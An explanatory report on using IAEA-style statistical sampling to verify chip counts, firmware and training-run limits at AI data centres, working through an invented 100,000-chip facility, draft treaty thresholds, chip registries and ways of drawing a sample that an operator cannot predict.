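# Statistical sampling of accelerators and racks in an inspected AI facility

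## What an inspector checks and why a sample can be enough

Statistical sampling means examining a randomly chosen part of a large collection to draw conclusions about the whole. Inspectors of nuclear material have used this method for decades. Since 2023, a few researchers have proposed using it to check compliance with any rules governments might agree on for data centres that train and run AI models. Such inspections remain almost entirely hypothetical. The closest existing practice is checking AI chips after they are exported from the United States.

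The operator runs the facility and declares what it holds and what it does. The inspector, who may work for a national regulator or a future international body, checks the declaration. Some papers call the operator the Prover and the inspector the Verifier.

### How an AI facility is built up

The basic unit is the accelerator, or chip, a specialised processor such as a data-centre GPU that does the arithmetic for training and running AI models. Operators rarely install chips one at a time. In Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems, four chips share a tray, a flat slide-out metal drawer that also holds ordinary processors and memory. Eighteen trays fit into one rack, a cabinet somewhat taller than a person, along with switches that connect all 72 chips so they can work on one job. Rows of racks fill a hall, and a large site has several halls.

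The running example is an invented facility with 100,000 accelerators in 25,000 trays. The trays fill 1,389 racks of 72 accelerators each, except that the last rack is two trays short. The racks are split among four halls of about 350 each. At roughly 130 kilowatts a rack, the computing equipment draws about 180 megawatts.

The same arithmetic gives an estimate of how many chips a site's power supply can support. A site with 950 megawatts for its computing equipment could power about 7,300 racks of the kind just described, or a little over half a million chips. The estimate is rough because sites mix chip models that need different amounts of power.

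Examining all of this by hand would be impractical. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) assumes that one inspector could verify at least 1,000 chips a year. At 1,000 chips each, checking the whole example facility would take 100 inspectors a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, had about 280 active inspectors in 2021.

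### Three questions

The operator gives the inspector a list of serial numbers and rack positions, and the inspector checks whether the hardware matches it. This check is meant to detect diversion, in which the operator has removed declared chips from the facility or replaced them with something else. Restricted chips do turn up where they should not. In *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center*, Bonifacic (2026) reported in November 2026 that Bloomberg journalists had traced one GB300 rack back to the server maker Gigabyte Technology.

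**Do the chips run the declared firmware?** Firmware is the low-level software that controls a chip and starts before any program the user loads. Several proposals rely on firmware to record what a chip has been doing, so an operator who can load an altered version can switch the recording off.

**Have the chips done only permitted work?** A rule might forbid training runs above a certain size. Misuse includes breaking such a rule with chips that are present and accounted for, and running them with altered firmware. This question is harder than the others because a forbidden training run may have ended weeks before the visit, while a missing chip is still missing when the inspector arrives. The natural unit for this question is the chip-day, which is one chip working for one day. The example facility uses 3 million chip-days in a 30-day month.

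Shavit's chip inspection combines all three checks. The inspector confirms that the serial number is the one requested, reads the chip's log, and then looks for physical tampering with the mechanism that keeps the log. The checks depend on one another because a log is only as reliable as the firmware that wrote it, and a clean firmware check is useless if the chip is a substitute.

### Why the operator's own list does not settle the matter

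Any competent operator already has inventory software that can list every chip, with its serial number and firmware version, in minutes. The inspector still needs to sample because she can't trust that list. It is part of the declaration she is checking, and the operator controls the machines that produce it. An operator who had sold 1,000 chips would probably alter the list to hide their absence.

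In its nuclear safeguards manual, the IAEA (1982) accepts that false records often come from innocent mistakes, but tells planners to assume that the operator falsified them to hide a diversion of nuclear material. This is because a plan that can detect deliberate falsification will also detect mistakes, whereas one designed only for mistakes could miss deliberate falsification.

An attestation is a statement of a chip's identity and firmware, signed with a key stored inside the chip. It is better evidence than a plain list because an operator cannot simply type one in. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool relies on these signed reports and covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). However, Nvidia supports attestation only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Timing signals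 between a chip and trusted servers can help locate the chip, but only to within about 20 miles at best, which is not precise enough to tell two neighbouring data centres apart.

Shavit raises a deeper objection. An operator has unlimited physical access to its chips, and hardware security specialists generally accept that someone with such access can defeat a chip's attestation. Most of these attacks cause damage that is very hard to hide from someone who later examines the chip, so an inspector on site can catch tampering that a remote query misses. A visit can still fail if the inspector only reads labels. US prosecutors allege that smugglers in the 2026 Super Micro case showed inspectors dummy servers carrying the right serial-number stickers.

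The operator's list is still useful because it commits the operator to 100,000 separate statements, any of which the inspector may test. It can also serve as the sampling list, from which the inspector draws the sample.

### What 300 random draws can show

Suppose the operator of the example facility has sold 1,000 chips, one in every hundred, and kept their entries on the list. Each of those entries is a defect, meaning a sampled item would fail to match its declaration. The inspector picks an entry at random and asks to see the chip. There is a 99% chance that it is in order. The chance that two random picks are both in order is 0.99 × 0.99, or 98%. Each further pick multiplies the figure by 0.99 again:

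| Random picks | Chance that every one is in order |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 200 | 13% |
| 300 | 4.9% |

An inspector who checks 300 chips, 0.3% of the facility, finds at least one gap about 95 times in 100. That 95% is the detection probability, and the remaining 5%, the chance of missing the violation, is the non-detection probability, written β. Both figures apply only to a violation of a stated size, here 1,000 chips. Inspectors call that size the goal quantity, the smallest diversion or misuse they design the inspection to catch.

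The chance of catching a defect depends on the share of defects and hardly at all on the size of the facility. If 1% of a million chips were missing, a sample of 300 would still miss them all only about 5% of the time. But when the goal quantity is a fixed number of chips, a larger facility needs a larger sample, because those chips are a smaller share of the list. If 1,000 chips were missing from a site of half a million, they would make up 0.2% of the list, and a sample of 300 would miss them all 55% of the time. If only 100 were missing from the example facility, the same sample would miss them all 74% of the time. A general formula gives the sample size needed in each case, but the inspector has to choose the goal quantity first.

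The calculation also assumes that the picks are random, that the operator cannot prepare for them, and that the check detects every defective item in the sample. The probability that a check detects a defective item once it is sampled is the identification probability, q. If the operator replaces the 1,000 missing chips with convincing dummies, and the check detects only half of the dummies sampled (q = 0.5), an inspector who picks 300 items will miss the diversion 22% of the time instead of 5%.

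### Two kinds of test, and what counts as detection

An attribute test has a yes-or-no result, such as whether a serial number matches or whether the signature on an attestation verifies. A variables test measures a quantity, such as the power a rack draws, and compares it with the declared value. According to the IAEA manual, the distinction depends on what the inspector does with the reading, not on the quality of the instrument. For example, tipping a container to feel whether it weighs about what it should is a valid attribute test.

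Inspectors need both attribute tests and measurements because an operator can cheat a lot on a few items or a little on many. A chip is either in its slot or not, so diversion mostly calls for attribute tests. Misuse can be spread across many racks. If each did a few per cent more work than declared, none would look wrong on its own, and only their combined measurements could show the excess.

For attribute tests, the IAEA manual uses a zero-acceptance plan, in which a single defect in the sample counts as detection. This plan allows a smaller sample than one that tolerates a defect. If 1% of chips are missing, 300 picks are enough for a 95% chance of detection under the zero-acceptance plan, while a plan that raises the alarm only at the second defect needs about 473.

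Innocent errors also trigger a detection. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 GPUs at a US supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% of the chips each year because of faults. At that rate the example facility would swap 450 chips a year, and staff would surely enter some of the changes in the inventory late. A detection therefore leads to an inquiry. The manual's options for the next step include checking the whole group of items and letting the operator correct the records before another inspection.

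### From nuclear material to chips

The IAEA took on its present task under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. States declare their nuclear material, and inspectors check the accounts. Plant operators measure all of their material, and inspectors cannot repeat all those measurements. Inspectors carry out about 2,900 field inspections a year, and a full inventory check at a large plant takes up to ten of them one to two weeks (Baker 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). The agency published the first volume of its statistical instructions in 1977. The 1982 volume, which explains the reasoning behind the methods, defines the zero-acceptance plan in the form given above.

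Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under the treaty's comprehensive safeguards. This is encouraging, but it may only mean that states that wanted to cheat did so elsewhere. Iraq, for example, ran its secret weapons programme outside the accounts that inspectors were checking.

Shavit and Baker applied the idea to AI in the same year. Shavit proposed that inspectors examine a random sample of each owner's chips for traces of forbidden training runs, and gave a formula for the sample size. For a world stock of 10 million chips, he estimated that about 232 inspectors could catch a run of 10²⁵ operations (a large one at the time) within 30 days of its end, with 90% probability. The estimated number of inspectors rises in proportion to the stock. Baker described separate inspections for diverted and tampered chips, both using random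 samples of serial numbers, and called this a demonstration of feasibility, not a policy suggestion. He estimated that detecting a violation involving 10,000 to 100,000 chips out of 2.5 billion would require between 58,000 and 580,000 chip examinations a year. By his rough count, the IAEA examines about 140,000 items a year.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart judged that combining a chip registry with physical inspection of a random sample was already technically feasible, with political access as the main obstacle. Harack, Trager and colleagues concluded in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. These conclusions are compatible because the first concerns where the chips are and the second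 concerns what they do. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues addressed the harder problem of verifying what chips do. They proposed six overlapping layers of checks, from security features inside the chips to whistleblower programmes, and noted that many of the technologies do not exist yet or have never faced a serious attack. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), goes beyond occasional visits and provides for continuous on-site verification of total chip usage.

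### What exists in December 2026

No international inspectorate samples chips in AI data centres. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) found in April that the international proposals were still at the conceptual or early negotiating stage. Ansari also found that the computing rules of the EU, the United States and the UK have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check.

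Export control comes closest to the inspections described here. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports of advanced chips, has the authority to visit foreign buyers. Avellar and Grunewald class on-site inspection as established and highly effective, but so costly that they would reserve it for high-risk exports. In their procedure, a smaller version of the one described here, inspectors obtain the serial numbers and a rack map beforehand, count the chips on site, and check the serial numbers of a random sample. However, BIS's records are a poor list to sample from because they show cumulative shipments rather than what is in a building today. Only one category of approved data centres must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. There is also no system of accredited outside auditors to share the work.

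Nvidia runs its own checks at customer sites after delivery. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the US Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed, a Malaysian data-centre operator, in June 2025 after Megaspeed resisted equipment inspections, according to The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026). A few days earlier, Nvidia had announced that it would make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for companies outside the United States that rent out its chips. Voltgrid News noted that Nvidia did not give a start date or say what would happen to operators that decline.

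## How many missing or misused chips an inspection must be able to catch

In the example facility, a sample of 300 chips would very probably expose the loss of 1,000 chips but would probably miss the loss of 100. The inspector therefore cannot choose a sample size or interpret a clean result until someone has set the goal quantity, which statistics cannot determine. In the IAEA (1982) planning method, the planner starts with given values for the goal quantity and β.

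### The IAEA's goal amounts

Nuclear goal amounts are weights, so the planner first converts kilograms into a number of items. If the goal amount is M and the average item contains x, a diverter who empties items completely needs M/x of them. The IAEA plans for this case because a diverter is less likely to be caught when fewer items are falsified. In one of the manual's examples, a fuel plant holds 12,000 items of 20 kg of uranium each, and the goal amount is 1,500 kg. The diverter has to empty 75 items, and the inspector's sample is meant to include at least one of them. A diverter who took only half of each item would have to falsify 150.

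The amounts derive from the IAEA's "significant quantity", which its 2022 glossary defines as roughly the amount of material with which the making of a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. A significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium. (At 5% enrichment, the 1,500 kg in the example would contain 75 kg of uranium-235.) The figures allow for material lost in processing and are the same for a small store and a large plant.

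The IAEA's detection goals began as the judgement of a committee. According to Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group proposed them in 1977, and the IAEA accepted them as provisional guidelines, not requirements. Cochran and his colleagues at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, wanted the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium cut about eightfold. They estimated that a technically advanced state needs only 3 kg of plutonium for a 20-kiloton weapon.

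Such a cut would require inspectors to check many more items. In another of the manual's examples, a store holds 360 containers with 0.375 kg of plutonium each. If the goal is to detect the loss of 8 kg, the diverter must empty 22 containers, and the inspector checks 48. If the goal is 1 kg, the diverter needs to empty only three, and the inspector would have to check more than 200. The 2022 glossary keeps the old values.

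### From training operations to chips

AI has no equivalent of a bomb's worth of plutonium. Most proposals limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and Shavit shows how to convert such a limit into a number of chips. Suppose a forbidden training run takes *H* operations and lasts *T* days, and one chip performs *a* operations per day. Each chip can contribute at most *a* × *T* operations, so the run needs at least *H*/(*aT*) chips.

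Shavit uses Nvidia's H100 as the reference chip and assumes it performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ per day. At that rate, a run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 116,000 chip-days, which is 1,290 chips running for 90 days or 317 chips running for a year.

The chips in the example facility are newer. For his estimate of a worldwide inspectorate, Shavit assumed a later chip three times as fast as the H100, which is a little faster than Nvidia's Blackwell chips at the same 16-bit precision. With that chip every figure falls to a third:

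| Size of run (operations) | H100s for 90 days | H100s for a year | Newer chips for 90 days | Newer chips for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 1,290 | 317 | 429 | 106 |
| 10²⁶ | 12,900 | 3,170 | 4,290 | 1,060 |

Better algorithms also lower the number of chips an inspection must be able to catch, because they reduce H. If developers learn to train an equally capable model with a third of the operations, inspectors enforcing a rule aimed at that capability have to catch 143 newer chips over 90 days instead of 429. Shavit accepts that inspectors would need ever larger samples to police a fixed level of capability, but argues that the runs of most concern are probably those near the frontier, which will still need a great many chips. This argument holds if the danger lies in being first to a new capability, but it is much weaker if the danger lies in the capability itself, because reaching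 a given level of capability takes less compute every year.

The formula gives a minimum because Shavit assumes that every chip works at full speed all the time. Real runs lose time to communication between chips and to breakdowns. At 50% use, a run would need 858 chips instead of 429. Planning for the minimum is cautious, whereas the IAEA builds losses into its significant quantity. An operator's negotiators would presumably ask for a similar allowance, which would halve the number of chips to check.

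The choice of T matters as much as the choice of H. The IAEA distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a significant quantity at once, from protracted diversion, in which it takes many small amounts over an accounting period. A training run can also be abrupt or protracted. A run of 10²⁵ operations spread over two years needs only 53 of the newer chips. Shavit calculates that stretching a run in this way raises the operator's chance of evasion by less than 5%, because inspectors who return regularly get more chances to pick each chip. If the operator instead used all 100,000 chips in the example facility, the run would take a little over nine hours. An inspector who looked only at what was running during her visit would almost certainly miss it, and the run would leave few traces in the logs. Shavit's inspectors rely on snapshots of a chip's memory, which he assumes each chip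 saves at random about once in ten days, so only about 3,800 of the 100,000 chips would save one during the run.

For misuse, the goal quantity is therefore better stated in chip-days, here about 38,600. A snapshot from before the run crossed the limit doesn't prove a violation, because the operator might have stopped there. His method therefore guarantees detection only of runs at least twice the size of the planned limit, and he suggests compensating by setting the planned limit at half the real one. This leaves about 19,300 chip-days in which a snapshot would be evidence of a violation.

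### The limits in draft agreements

Proposed limits on the size of AI training runs differ by a factor of a thousand. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying AI agreements, of which four, all from 2025, name a threshold. The strictest, the draft treaty against the premature creation of superintelligence, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. *Building the Pause Button* (Al Ramiah and colleagues) would ban them above 10²⁵. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre) would ban them above 10²⁷ and require a licence from 10²⁵.

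| Draft | Ban starts at (operations) | Newer chips needed for 90 days | Share of the example facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft superintelligence treaty | 10²⁴ | 43 | 0.04% |
| *Building the Pause Button* | 10²⁵ | 429 | 0.4% |
| *A Narrow Path*, *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ | 42,900 | 43% |

At the example facility, six random picks would give a 95% chance of including a chip that took part in a run of 10²⁷ operations. For a run of 10²⁴ operations, the inspector would need about 6,700 picks. The last two drafts also cap processing speed, at 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations per second, and the example facility would exceed both caps at full speed. The draft treaty also has a tier that requires monitoring of training from 10²² operations, which a single newer chip can perform in about 39 days. An inspector would have to sample nearly the whole site to reliably find one chip, so enforcing this tier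 depends on the treaty's provision for continuous verification of all chip use.

Koopmanschap and Barten compare how three enforcement tasks hold up as thresholds come down: finding hidden data centres, keeping new chips from reaching uncontrolled owners, and making sure that known, monitored chips do nothing forbidden. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail first. Satellites can pick out a site of about 10,000 H100s, which draws some 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. A site of 1,000 looks like an ordinary commercial building, and 100 fit into a shipping container. They point out that the 10,000 figure rests on one open-source analysis. Deliberate concealment could hide larger sites.

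In 12 days, a hidden site just below that size could finish a run of 10²⁵ operations, enough to break the rule in the stricter drafts. A run of 10²⁷ operations would take it more than three years, so one undetected site is a modest worry under the looser drafts.

They think checks on known chips hold up better under a lower threshold, because inspectors still monitor each chip individually. This reasoning assumes that inspectors, cameras and sensors are permanently on site, so it does not apply to sampling. A sampling inspector looks at a few hundred chips and relies on the violation being large enough to turn up among them. If the threshold is ten times lower, there are a tenth as many defects to find, and the sample has to be almost ten times as large.

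Rules on research would be even harder to verify by sampling. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the algorithmic advances behind the large language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of these advances on the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, using around 10²¹ operations. One tray of four newer chips can perform that many operations in a day. An inspector would have to examine more than half of the chips in the example facility to have a 95% chance of picking at least one from a particular tray.

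### A share of the site or a fixed number of chips

Instead of deriving the goal quantity from a forbidden run, negotiators could set it as a share of each site, say 1%. At the example facility this gives the 1,000 chips of the earlier calculation. The two approaches part ways as sites get larger or smaller:

| Chips on site | 1% of the site | What that 1% could compute in 90 days | 429 chips as a share of the site |
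|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 2 × 10²⁴ | 4.3% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 0.43% |
| 500,000 | 5,000 | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 0.09% |

Setting the amount an inspection must catch as a fixed share of a site's chips makes inspections predictable, because the sample hardly grows with the site. Avenhaus, Canty and Krieger derive this result in the sampling chapter of a European course text, Abbas and Peerani's *Nuclear Safeguards and Non-Proliferation* (2023). Predictability would suit an inspectorate with a small staff, and also the operator of a very large site, who would face about 300 checks however much it built. But at a site of half a million chips, the operator could take 4,000 chips for a run nine times over a limit of 10²⁵ and still stay below the amount the inspection was designed to catch. An operator could also merge several sites into one on paper to raise the number of chips that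 could go missing without reaching that amount.

A government worried about a rival's secret training run would want the fixed number, because 429 chips can do the same work wherever they come from. The operator of a small site would want it too, because 429 chips are a large share of its total and a few dozen checks would find them. The burden falls on big operators. In Shavit's table of samples, to catch a run of about 10²⁵ operations with 90% probability, inspectors would check 771 chips a year for an owner of 100,000 H100s and 77,200 for an owner of ten million.

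Cochran's paper shows that a fixed threshold like the IAEA's significant quantity can be too small to detect at a very large plant. Plants that extract plutonium from spent fuel cannot account for about 0.5% to 1% of the plutonium they process. At a pilot plant handling 80 tonnes of fuel a year, that is between half and one significant quantity a year. Some commercial plants are ten times larger, and Cochran estimates that a state could remove a significant quantity from one in about a month without detection. Chips are easier because an inspector can count them exactly. But the same problem arises if she relies on a measured total such as the site's power draw, because 429 chips account for about 0.4% of it.

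An inspector can use both goals by planning for whichever is smaller. That is the 1% share at sites of up to about 43,000 chips and 429 chips at larger sites.

### How sure the inspection should be

The IAEA has used different detection probabilities. The worked examples in its 1982 manual set β at 0.05, which means a 95% chance of detection. The current glossary describes targets that the agency sets when it plans safeguards for each state. Its example is a check on fresh reactor fuel with a 50% chance of finding items that are missing all or most of their material. Shavit uses 90%.

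An inspection with a 95% chance of detection needs about 4.3 times as many picks as one with a 50% chance, and going from 95% to 99% takes roughly half as many again. A lower chance per visit can be reasonable if inspectors return. If the same chips stay missing and each sample is drawn afresh, three monthly visits with a 63% chance each give a 95% chance of detection over a 90-day run. Repeat visits lose this benefit if the operator can bring the chips back in time for them.

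Operators will probably know the goal quantity, since a treaty would have to state it or the limit behind it. Taking slightly fewer chips would not help them much, because the detection probability declines gradually below the goal. If the goal is 429 chips and the inspector plans for a 95% chance of detecting a loss that size, she still has a 94% chance of detecting a loss of 400 and a 78% chance of detecting a loss of half the goal.

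### Runs split across sites

An operator could instead take a few chips from each of many sites. Suppose ten sites the size of the example facility each contribute 43 chips to a run of 10²⁵ operations. At the failure rate mentioned earlier, each site replaces 450 chips a year because of ordinary faults, so the operator could explain 43 missing chips as five weeks of replacements. Shavit raises the same problem for separate owners, and notes that a government could force several firms to take part.

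The IAEA manual solves this problem for a diversion split among strata, and the same solution works for sites. The inspector samples every site as though the whole goal quantity were missing there. In the example, this gives her only a 26% chance of finding a gap at any one site, but the chance that she finds no gap at any of the ten sites is 0.74^10, or 5%. The split does not have to be even. The manual works through three ways of dividing 1,500 kg of uranium among seven strata, and the chance of missing the diversion stays between 4.3% and 4.9%.

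Shavit's remedy is to treat all owners as one and sample from their combined stock. The total number of chips sampled stays about the same. Ten samples of about 700 chips make 7,000, and a single sample from a combined list of a million chips would also need about 7,000.

Either way, one body has to see all the results and treat a single missing chip at any site as a detection. If ten national regulators each inspected their own site and did not share the findings, each would have a roughly one-in-four chance of finding a missing chip, and any that found one would have good reason to blame a clerical error.

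Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres too, because advances in distributed training could let several groups of around 5,000 chips carry out one large run together. Ten such groups of newer chips could complete a run of 10²⁷ operations in 77 days.

The same holds for the accounting of computing work that Scher and Thiergart describe, in which a data centre shows that its unverified chip-hours are too few for a violation. Those hours have to be added up across every site. If the example facility left 0.1% of its chip-days unexplained over 90 days, that would be 9,000 chip-days, far short of the 38,600 that a run of 10²⁵ needs, but five such facilities would together have enough.

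Sampling covers only the sites that inspectors can enter. If half of the 429 chips are at sites outside the agreement, the detection probability drops from 95% to 78%. If all of them are, sampling the declared sites cannot detect the run.

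## Listing the chips and drawing the sample

A random sample can include only the chips on the sampling list. Much of the work therefore comes before the draw, in obtaining the list and finding out which chips are missing from it.

### The declaration

Avellar and Grunewald would have a company hand over its export licence, its end-use statement, and the shipping and receiving logs that confirm the chips' arrival, along with the inventory of serial numbers and the rack map. The company would also name the staff who will accompany the inspectors, and the inspectors would check the staff's credentials at the door to guard against impostors. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during an inspection.

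Sampling requires merging the inventory and the rack map into one file. In the example facility, this file would have 100,000 rows, each with a serial number, hall, rack, tray and position in the tray, so that the inspector can use any row to find one chip.

Asking for these documents a week ahead also tells the operator that a visit is coming. Declarations on a fixed schedule avoid this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would have each state file a register of its chips within 120 days of the agreement taking effect and update it at least every 90 days, so inspectors could have the list before they arrive. An operator that does not want its rack map on someone else's server could instead deposit a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. It would give inspectors the file itself when they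 arrive, and they would check that it matches the fingerprint.

### Records the operator does not control

Software can compare every row of the operator's file with the manufacturer's sales records, so this step needs no sampling. If the manufacturer shipped 101,000 serial numbers to a company that declares 100,000, the company has 1,000 chips to explain before inspectors enter the facility. Inspectors can also check the file against customs filings, air waybills and carriers' tracking data, which an operator would usually need other people's help to falsify.

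Avellar and Grunewald explain why US export records show only cumulative shipments. BIS knows quantities and end users from licence applications and export filings, which describe chips on their way out of the country. Its general record-keeping rules do not require an inventory log afterwards, so the total does not fall when a chip breaks or moves. Suppose the owner of the example facility has imported 104,000 chips over three years. About 1,350 of them replaced faulty chips, at the failure rate given earlier, and another 2,650 went to a second site. The facility truthfully declares 100,000 chips, 4,000 fewer than the export record shows. That innocent difference is more than nine times the goal quantity of 429 chips, so it could easily conceal a diversion of that size.

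Resale makes the records even less reliable. Nvidia sells partly through server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, and partly through a few large distributors that supply a scattered network of resellers. Avellar and Grunewald think nobody could follow every chip through these channels, and suggest tracing the documents for a random sample from manufacturer to final facility. Because documents can be forged, they expect this to work only against cheats of low to moderate sophistication. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough to fill the example facility four times.

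### Chip registries

A registry would fill these gaps by recording each chip's owner and location as they change. Scher and Thiergart knew of no central tracking of the millions of existing AI chips, but thought governments could set up a register of owners and locations in under a year. They expect new chips to be much easier to track than old ones because fewer than 20 factories make them. Ansari also considers a registry feasible in the near term and compares it to states' accounts of nuclear material.

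The proposals differ mainly in who must report what. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) suggested that BIS use its existing powers to require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would start an international "Secure Chips Agreement" by giving each chip a unique identifier and setting up a registry to which producers, sellers and resellers report transfers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), the Pause Button proposal with the 10²⁵ limit, would register chips at manufacture and log their owners, declared uses and transfers. It also calls for certified outside auditors to visit large data centres, and warns that without credible checks the system could become merely symbolic.

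The draft treaty has the most extensive requirements. Its register lists each chip's location, type and serial number, and how the chips are connected. States must give 14 days' notice of any transfer and wait for approval, and a broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction. Together, these rules would account for the 4,000-chip difference above, because every departure would be recorded when it happened.

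The treaty exempts groups of chips equivalent to 16 H100s or fewer from the register. A tray of four newer chips counts as about 12 H100s, so an owner could lawfully keep one in an undeclared office. The treaty forbids owners to pool or network such trays, but 108 of them would hold the 429 chips, and an inspector could not use the register to find them.

### Chips that have no row

A random sample drawn from a list can't include a chip that isn't on it, however good the list's source. Suppose the operator of the example facility buys 1,000 extra chips through a front company, installs them in 14 more racks, and declares the other 100,000 truthfully. An inspector who checked all 100,000 listed chips would find every one in its place, while the undeclared chips could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in 39 days.

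Accountants who audit a warehouse deal with the same problem by sampling in both directions. Going from list to floor, the inspector draws a row from the declaration and looks for that chip, which catches chips the operator has sold, moved or replaced. Going from floor to list, she picks a position in a hall and looks up the serial number of whatever is there, which catches chips the operator never declared. In the example, 1,000 of the 101,000 chips on the floor are missing from the declaration, so 300 floor picks have a 95% chance of hitting at least one. Baker treats the two directions as separate types of inspection, "diversion detection" and "undeclared item", but one visit can cover both. Each direction needs its own sample, which roughly doubles the work.

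The inspector cannot rely on the operator's rack map for the floor picks, because an operator hiding 14 racks would leave them off it. She has to walk each hall, number the racks she sees, and then draw a rack, a tray and a chip at random.

Checks in either direction miss chips in rooms the inspector does not enter. To find them, Baker suggests comparing the building with its declared design, searching areas that supposedly hold no servers, and using cameras and satellites to watch for undeclared construction. The inspector would also have reason to look for hidden chips if the site used more power than its declared chips need.

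### Dividing the site

The inspector next divides the rows into strata, for instance by hall and chip model, with the storeroom spares as a separate stratum. Different models may need different checks, and giving each hall a fixed share of the sample ensures that none is nearly unvisited by chance. With 300 picks, about 75 come from each of the four halls.

Dividing the sample this way doesn't reduce the chance of detection. If the operator took all 1,000 chips from one hall, 4% of that hall's 25,000 would be missing, and 75 picks there would find at least one missing 95% of the time, the same as 300 picks across the whole site. The inspector should not skip the same hall on every visit, because the operator would soon learn where to take chips from.

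### Who supplies the random numbers

The IAEA manual covers drawing a sample with a printed table of random numbers, a pocket calculator or a computer. Any of these works if both sides trust the person using it, but they may not trust that person.

An operator who chose the numbers could steer the inspector towards chips that are in place. If the inspector chose them alone, an operator accused over a single chip could allege that it was not chosen at random. *Unpredictable Sampling*, a page by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a similar situation at a port, where officials test one crate of fruit, find a pest and stop the whole cargo from unloading. The other crates turn out to be clean, and the officials admit that an anonymous caller told them which crate to test.

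NIST offers a public randomness beacon, a service that publishes random numbers with a time stamp and a signature. The two sides could agree in advance to draw the sample using the numbers published at 9:00 on the day, and agree on the formula that turns them into row numbers. Neither side can know the numbers beforehand, and anyone can repeat the calculation later. The operator has to commit to its declaration before 9:00. Otherwise it could work out which rows the formula selects and reorder the file to keep the gaps out of the sample.

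The operator sees the beacon's numbers when the inspector does, so if the formula uses only those numbers, he can work out the entire sample before she reaches the first rack. She can prevent this by adding a long secret number of her own. Before 9:00 she gives the operator a hash of that number, so she cannot change it later, and the formula then uses both her number and the beacon's. After the visit she reveals the secret number, and the operator confirms that she followed the formula.

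A government that distrusts a beacon run by a US agency could have the operator announce a number instead, once the inspector has handed over her hash. That satisfies the operator and the inspector, but it would not satisfy a third government that suspects them of fixing the sample together. A beacon is better for that purpose. NIST no longer updates its page on the method, so negotiators would be unwise to tie an agreement to its beacon alone.

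### What early knowledge is worth to the operator

When 1,000 of 100,000 chips are missing, a sample of 300 rows contains only about three gaps on average. An operator who learns the selection in time has to deal with those three and can ignore the other 997. If the missing chips are at a nearby site, a van can bring back the right ones. If they have gone for good, the operator needs spares with false labels, which a closer check of the chip may expose. The table assumes that the inspector accepts whatever she finds in a filled slot:

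| Gaps the operator can fill in time | Chance that the inspector still finds one |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 58% |
| 3 | 35% |
| 5 | 8% |
| 8 | 0.4% |

An operator who knows only the date of the visit can't tell which of the missing chips will be sampled, so it would have to return 900 of the 1,000 to cut the inspector's chance of finding one missing to 26%. An operator who knows the selection can lower that chance further by returning only four.

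Excusing drawn chips does the same damage. If the operator says three of them are behind a locked door and the inspector checks their neighbours instead, those three may well be the missing ones. A drawn chip has to stay in the sample until the inspector has seen it.

The inspector can protect the sample by naming the next few racks only when she is ready to walk to them. If she reads out all 300 sampled rows at the start and the operator fills every gap outside the first 100, only those 100 picks can reveal a gap, and the detection probability falls from 95% to 63%.

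How much notice inspectors give of the visit itself is for negotiators to decide. Baker reports that IAEA inspectors used to give 24 hours' notice of certain inspections at declared sites. States that accept the Additional Protocol, an agreement that widens inspectors' rights, grant access within two hours. The draft treaty suggests placing chips where inspectors can reach them within 12 hours of landing at an international airport, which limits how much they can surprise a site unless they live nearby.

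The Chip Security Act, a US bill meant to stop smuggling, is looser. It would require exported AI chips to have a security mechanism, and "periodic" on-site audits would qualify as one. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" does not imply random or short-notice visits, so an operator could move incriminating equipment before an audit. The Commerce Department could also choose another mechanism and require no visits. In November the bill was one of three chip security bills under consideration for the Senate's annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

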